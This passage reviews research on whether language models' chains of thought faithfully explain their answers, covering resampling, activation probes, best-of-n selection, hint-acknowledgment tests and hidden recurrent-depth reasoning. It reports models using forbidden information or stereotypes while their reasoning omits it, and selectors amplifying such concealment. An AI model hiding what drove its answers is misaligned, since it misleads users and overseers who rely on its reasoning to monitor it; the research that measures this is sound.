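Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point after which further reasoning no longer changes the answer. They did this without resampling the reasoning, by cutting each chain after every sentence, forcing the model to answer with greedy decoding, and recording its confidence. The commitment boundary is the sentence at which confidence rises most. For OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b on a set of mathematics problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer tended to emerge in one step.

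Where the boundary fell depended mainly on the model. Google's Gemma 4 reached it after 13 to 23 percent of the chain, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 percent. The rest of the chain often contained rechecking and expressions of doubt, even though the forced answer was already stable.

To test the boundary, the researchers changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition problems. When they changed a fifth of the numbers after the boundary, 95 percent of answers stayed the same. When they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed a fifth of its numbers, 61 percent stayed the same. Part of this gap comes from the design, since the model could still use the intact text before the boundary in the first test. When they changed half of the numbers after the boundary, 28 percent of answers changed, so text after the boundary can still affect the answer.

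Forced answers and rollouts can also give different results for when the model commits to an answer. In the base-16 problem, rollouts tend to reach the right answer from the moment the model starts the conversion, well before it could give that answer if interrupted. In other cases, a model can already give an answer if interrupted but would often change it if allowed to continue. Rollouts better indicate what the system would have returned, because nothing interrupts the model in normal use.

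### Cost and coverage

Resampling requires many rollouts. The chains in the study by Bogdan and colleagues averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. At 100 rollouts per sentence, analysing an average chain in full takes 14,400 rollouts, or about 30 million tokens if the rollouts are as long as the text they replace. Wei and colleagues also describe resampling as computationally intensive when they compare it with AttriCoT. Macar and colleagues consider their approach better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it runs.

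The method also measures little when every rollout gives the same answer, so Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved about half the time, and the résumé study used only eight prompts with variable decisions. The findings therefore describe borderline cases. On an easy problem, every step can have zero effect even if the model needs some reasoning to solve it, because the model would reach the answer another way whenever one step was missing. Zero effects for every step therefore don't show that the chain as a whole was unnecessary.

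Apart from the early work on GPT-3.5, these results come from open-weight models, most of them small. To run these experiments, a researcher has to see the chain of thought and make the model continue from the middle of it. Outsiders cannot do this with OpenAI's recent commercial models, for example, because OpenAI hides the reasoning from developers.

### Predicting importance from activations

Researchers might also estimate a step's importance from the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes the text. This would take less computation than resampling. Bigelow and colleagues suggested in 2024 that activations might predict forking without any sampling. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea on five open-weight models and two sets of mathematics problems.

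One paper defines a reasoning step as important if the model can no longer reach the right answer without it. Its method uses gradients to rank the sentences of a correct chain by their influence on later text, then removes them one by one as long as the model can still answer correctly and the remaining text is reasonably probable under the model. Between 18 and 31 percent of the steps remained.

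Next, they trained probes, small classifiers that read the activations, to tell important steps from removable ones. The probes were right at least 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and at most 60 percent for a strong language model that read the text instead. The activations for a step depend only on that step and the text before it, so the probes can predict whether the step is important before the model writes anything further. Activations from one model also predicted which steps were important for another.

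The probes had a somewhat easier task than these figures suggest, because the training and test data left out many borderline steps. The gradient ranking used to make the labels was only slightly better than chance at finding a small sufficient set of steps. Removing steps in random order left between 22 and 33 percent of them, and did better than the gradient ranking for one model and dataset pair.

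More importantly for explaining an answer, a step that is removable in this sense can still have a large effect under resampling. In the base-16 problem, a researcher could delete the sentence that starts the conversion and keep the calculations that follow, and the model might still answer 19. But without that sentence, the model would often not have written those calculations. A probe trained on resampling results could detect this kind of importance, but its training labels would again require many rollouts.

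## What the displayed reasoning says about a selected answer

Most users cannot resample a chain of thought or read a network's activations, so the displayed reasoning is usually the only explanation they get. When a selector chose the answer, even an honest generator could not explain that choice in its reasoning, because it finished writing before the selector compared the candidates. In the hotel example, the chain might correctly include the station as a reason for recommending X, but it would not show that the selector chose X over Y because the prompt included a request for a brief answer.

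Selection also changes which kinds of chain users see, and a short formula gives the size of the change.

### The selection identity

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of a model's chains of thought have some property, such as naming the real cause of the answer. Let $A$ be 1 for a chain with the property and 0 for any other. Let $C$ be 1 for a chain that passes some filter and 0 for the rest. The rate over all chains is the average $E[A]$. The product $AC$ is 1 only for chains that have the property and pass the filter, so the rate among the chains that pass is $E[AC]/E[C]$. Subtracting the rate over all chains from the rate among those that pass gives the shift, $\Delta$. Over the common denominator $E[C]$, its numerator is $E[AC] - E[A]\,E[C]$, which is the covariance of $A$ and $C$. Since $E[C]$ is the probability of passing the filter,

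$$\Delta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,C)}{P(C=1)}$$

The covariance is positive when chains with the property pass more often than other chains. The formula holds regardless of where the chains came from or why some passed.

For example, suppose that of 100 chains, 50 have the property, 60 pass the filter, and 36 have the property and pass. The property's rate rises from 50 percent among all chains to 36/60, or 60 percent, among those that pass. The covariance is $0.36 - 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.06$, and dividing it by the pass rate of 0.6 gives the shift of 0.10.

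### Faithfulness tests on correct answers

*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) applies this identity to the common research practice of testing whether a model's reasoning is faithful using only questions it answered correctly. Pan and Pan reviewed the methods of 18 papers and found several kinds of filter. For instance, Bogdan and colleagues used only correct chains in one analysis of general-knowledge questions, but balanced correct and incorrect chains in their work on mathematics. Other papers kept only cases where the model gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought, or where a hint changed the answer. The review covers selected papers, so it does not show how common each practice is.

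Pan and Pan generated arithmetic tasks in which each result feeds into later ones. They counted the model as correct ($C$) if it got the original task right. They also gave it a version with one intermediate value changed, and it passed the faithfulness test ($A$) if it gave the new correct answer. A program calculated the right answer to both versions, so they could score $A$ even when the model got the original task wrong.

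| Model | Tasks | Correct | Passed the test, all tasks | Passed the test, correct tasks only | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | 1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | 2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | 7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | 6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |

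All four gaps are positive, but only the last two are clearly different from zero. A model that answers every task correctly has no gap, because the filter then removes nothing.

Task difficulty is a plausible cause of the gap, since a harder task lowers the chance of both a correct answer and a pass. Pan and Pan grouped the tasks by the number of operations they could have edited. Differences between these groups accounted for 42.8 percent of the gap for GLM-5.3, with an interval from 27 to 69 percent. A different measure of difficulty accounted for 26.6 percent. Both figures describe associations, and the rest of the gap remains unexplained. Another possible cause is that models sometimes reach a correct answer by a shortcut that bypasses their written reasoning, but Pan and Pan detected no shortcuts in the main runs, and the simplest version of this theory predicted gaps six to twelve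 times as large as those observed.

The experiment shows that the filter can matter at realistic accuracy levels, but it is weaker evidence about faithfulness itself. The model solved the original and the edited version as separate tasks, so $A$ comes close to measuring whether it could solve a second, similar problem. A model that solves one of a pair will tend to solve the other. Pan and Pan also counted missing answers as failures, and all four gaps shrank when they left those answers out.

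### From correct answers to winning candidates

Pan and Pan's identity holds for any filter, including a best-of-n selector. They do not discuss best-of-n sampling, so this application is an inference from the algebra, not an experimental result.

Let $C$ be 1 if a candidate drawn at random from the $n$ is selected and 0 otherwise, and let $A$ be 1 if its reasoning gives the real cause of its answer and 0 otherwise. Since $P(C=1) = 1/n$, selection shifts the average of $A$ by $n \times \mathrm{Cov}(A,C)$. For example, if 50 percent of all candidates give the real cause but only 30 percent of those selected from batches of four do, the covariance is −0.05 and the shift is $4 \times (-0.05) = -0.20$.

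How far the rate can move depends on the number of candidates. Suppose each candidate has the property with probability $p$, independently of the others. The extreme cases are a selector that always prefers chains without the property and one that always prefers chains with it. By the same counting as in the hotel example, the rate among winners lies between

$$p^n \quad\text{and}\quad 1-(1-p)^n$$

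With $p = 0.3$ and eight candidates, the lower limit is below 0.0001 and the upper limit is 0.94. So if we know only that 30 percent of a model's chains name the real cause, we know almost nothing about how often the chains that users of a best-of-8 system read will name it. To find that rate, researchers have to measure it on the selected chains.

The selector changes which chains of reasoning reach the user but doesn't alter the chains themselves. A candidate's reasoning therefore describes the causes of its own answer exactly as well after selection as before.

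### When a selector favours misleading explanations

A reward model reads the prompt and the response, so it cannot tell whether an explanation matches what caused the answer. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested whether such a selector favours responses that break a rule without admitting it. They used two settings, both with Llama 3.1 8B as the generator:

- In "Math Book", the model answered multiple-choice algebra problems. The prompt contained the solution to each problem and an instruction not to use it.
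- In "BiasQA", the model chose a male or female pronoun for a sentence such as one about a client and a toolmaker. The prompt told it not to rely on stereotypes about professions.

The researchers used a larger language model to check whether each chain of thought mentioned using the forbidden information. They measured how much the answers actually depended on that information by replacing the solution with an unrelated one, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". The table compares single samples with the best of 16, as scored by a 27-billion-parameter reward model.

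| Measure | One sample | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Math Book: correct answers | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Math Book: increase in accuracy due to the solution | 18.8 points | 15.0 points |
| Math Book: chains that acknowledge the solution | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| BiasQA: stereotypical answers | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| BiasQA: increase in stereotypical answers due to the profession | 7.6 points | 20.9 points |
| BiasQA: chains that acknowledge the stereotype | 23.3% | 30.3% |

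The evidence is clearer in BiasQA, where selection nearly tripled the influence of the profession while acknowledgments rose by only 7 points. In Math Book, selection also improved the answers when the solution was missing, so the higher accuracy alone doesn't show more cheating. But when Ferreira and colleagues compared individual answers with and without the forbidden information, the number of misleading explanations grew with the number of candidates in both BiasQA and Math Book.

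Their remedy gives the reward model a causal attribution. For each candidate, the generator answers the prompt again with the forbidden information removed. If the answer changes, the system appends a sentence to the candidate saying that the candidate used the information, and the reward model scores the longer text. A stricter version adds the sentence only if the original answer was the correct or stereotypical one and the new answer is not. In best-of-16 selection, the stricter version removed 41 percent of the forbidden information's effect on the answers in Math Book and 71 percent in BiasQA. The looser version removed 9 and 32 percent, respectively.

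Reward models also shape generators through training, so even an answer generated without selection can reflect a reward model's preferences. Ferreira and colleagues had the reward model rank ten responses to each prompt, then trained the generator to prefer the highest-ranked response to the lowest. In BiasQA, this raised the share of misleading explanations from 13.7 to 20.8 percent under greedy decoding. With strict attributions in the ranking, the share was 12.3 percent. Training with a smaller reward model gave a share of 13.2 percent even without attributions, so the effect depends on the reward model.

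The attributions are noisy because each one compares two random draws, so an answer can change by chance, especially when there are only two pronouns to choose from. This may partly explain why the looser version did worse. Someone must also know in advance which information to remove, and an operator who knows that could often delete it from the prompt instead.

### How often models mention a hint

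In a widely used test of faithfulness, researchers add a hint to a question and, when the model switches to the hinted answer, check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it switched, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent.

In March 2026, Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and with six kinds of hint, all favouring a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their chains acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size had little to do with it. The kind of hint mattered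 more:

| Hint | Chains that acknowledge it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question's metadata contain this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% |

The sixth hint, which moved the favoured answer to the first position, rarely changed a model's choice.

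In Young's study, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8 percent of cases, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. The main figures come from the judgments of one language model, Claude Sonnet 4. A second method, which combines keywords with a panel of three other models, gives an overall rate of 82.6 percent and raises Qwen3.5-27B's rate from 68.3 to 98.9 percent. Mention rates therefore depend on the hints and the classifier as well as the model.

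Young also compared the thinking text with the final answers, using keywords alone. About 87.5 percent of the thinking texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 percent of the answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 percent. Someone who sees only the final answer therefore misses most of the mentions. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgment, but the gap could also arise because a short answer to a multiple-choice question seldom lists everything the model considered. The keyword method also counts thinking texts that mention a hint only to dismiss it.

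### Does an omission make reasoning unfaithful?

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider such omissions strong evidence that a chain of thought cannot serve as an explanation without further checks. The November 2026 version sets out four conditions for a faithful chain. Its steps must affect the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the reasoning, the chain must include every critical cause, and its steps must follow the appropriate standards of reasoning.

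Barez and colleagues give the example of the sum 36 + 59. Research on the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that the model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for numbers near 36 and 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues argue that such mismatches are likely to persist, because a network carries out many computations in parallel and a chain of thought is a single sequence of text.

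They also had a language model classify excerpts from 1,000 papers about chain of thought to estimate how much researchers rely on these texts. In 21.7 percent of the papers, a method or safety argument depended on the chain reflecting a model's real computation. This was true of 14 out of 35 medical papers.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that an account can be incomplete without being false. They ran the hint test on three small models, and it labelled at least 80 percent of the chains unfaithful. Replacing those chains with three dots changed more than 20 percent of the answers in many settings, and 60 percent in one. Those chains had contributed to the answers even though they left out the hint.

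To find out whether the models could mention the hint at all, Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 responses to each question. If $n$ of these give the hinted answer and $c$ of the $n$ mention the hint, the chance that at least one of $k$ chains mentions it is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over questions. With a hint from a professor, Gemma 3 4B reached almost 0.9 for 16 chains, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. With hints in metadata or visual markings, extra samples barely helped. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness.

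The measure is lenient because it rises with $k$ for any model that ever mentions the hint. A model that mentions it in only 13 percent of its chains would reach 0.89 with 16 chains, but a user who reads one chain would still usually find no mention. With a best-of-16 answer, a discarded chain may mention the hint even if the displayed one does not. An operator who keeps the discarded chains can search them for influences that the displayed chain omits. A mention in a discarded chain would show that the hint can affect the generator, but not that it determined the selected answer.

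Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can influence the answer through a chain of thought that never mentions the hint. This agrees with the nudged reasoning that Macar and colleagues observed by resampling.

The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that a chain that omits a shortcut can be "lossy, not false", and that models may need their written steps to solve hard problems. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains are faithful, and they too recommend causal tests. The two sides still disagree mainly about whether an explanation must be complete to count as faithful. Whether or not the chain for a selected answer is called faithful, it leaves out the selector, so a reader who takes it as the whole explanation will be wrong about why they received that answer.

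### Reasoning that users cannot read

Some products display a summary written by another model instead of the chain that the generator wrote. Summarizing is another filter, so the selection identity applies to the summary's sentences. If sentences that mention a hint are less likely than others to be kept, they will make up a smaller share of the summary than of the chain. An outsider also cannot resample from a point in the summary, because the generator never produced that text.

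Some efficiency methods change which parts of the chain the model can use. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*, describes one called Prefix Sliding, which keeps the prompt and the last several thousand reasoning tokens but discards many of those in between. Running the full chain back through the network would then give misleading attributions, because the answer could depend directly on tokens that were no longer available when the model wrote it.

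A model can also do more of its work without producing text. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* first reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a method called recurrent depth. An ordinary network passes its internal numbers through each layer once before it produces a token. With recurrent depth, the numbers go through the same block of layers several times, and the extra passes produce no text. According to Kahn, several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further.

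OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of computation in the company's current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He and several colleagues said that OpenAI had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, GPT-5.6 Sol, but does not mention recurrent depth. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

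The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka points out that reusing layers does not by itself remove the visible chain of thought. It adds computation before each token, as a larger model would. But a model with more computation per token may need fewer written steps. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) calls Pachocki's figure reassuring about Astra but notes that developers might later increase the number of passes easily. Results from experiments with smaller models are mixed on whether many passes are practical. One model ran with 64 passes, but the largest looped model published by mid-2026 used two.

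Hidden reasoning would make a sentence's total effect on the answer easier to measure, but an auditor could no longer read or resample the intermediate thought. Suppose the hotel model chose between location and price within its layers instead of in a written thought, and its overall probability of recommending X stayed the same. Leave-one-out on the answer would then give sentence A its full score of 0.69, instead of the 0.01 it gets when a written thought comes between the sentence and the answer.
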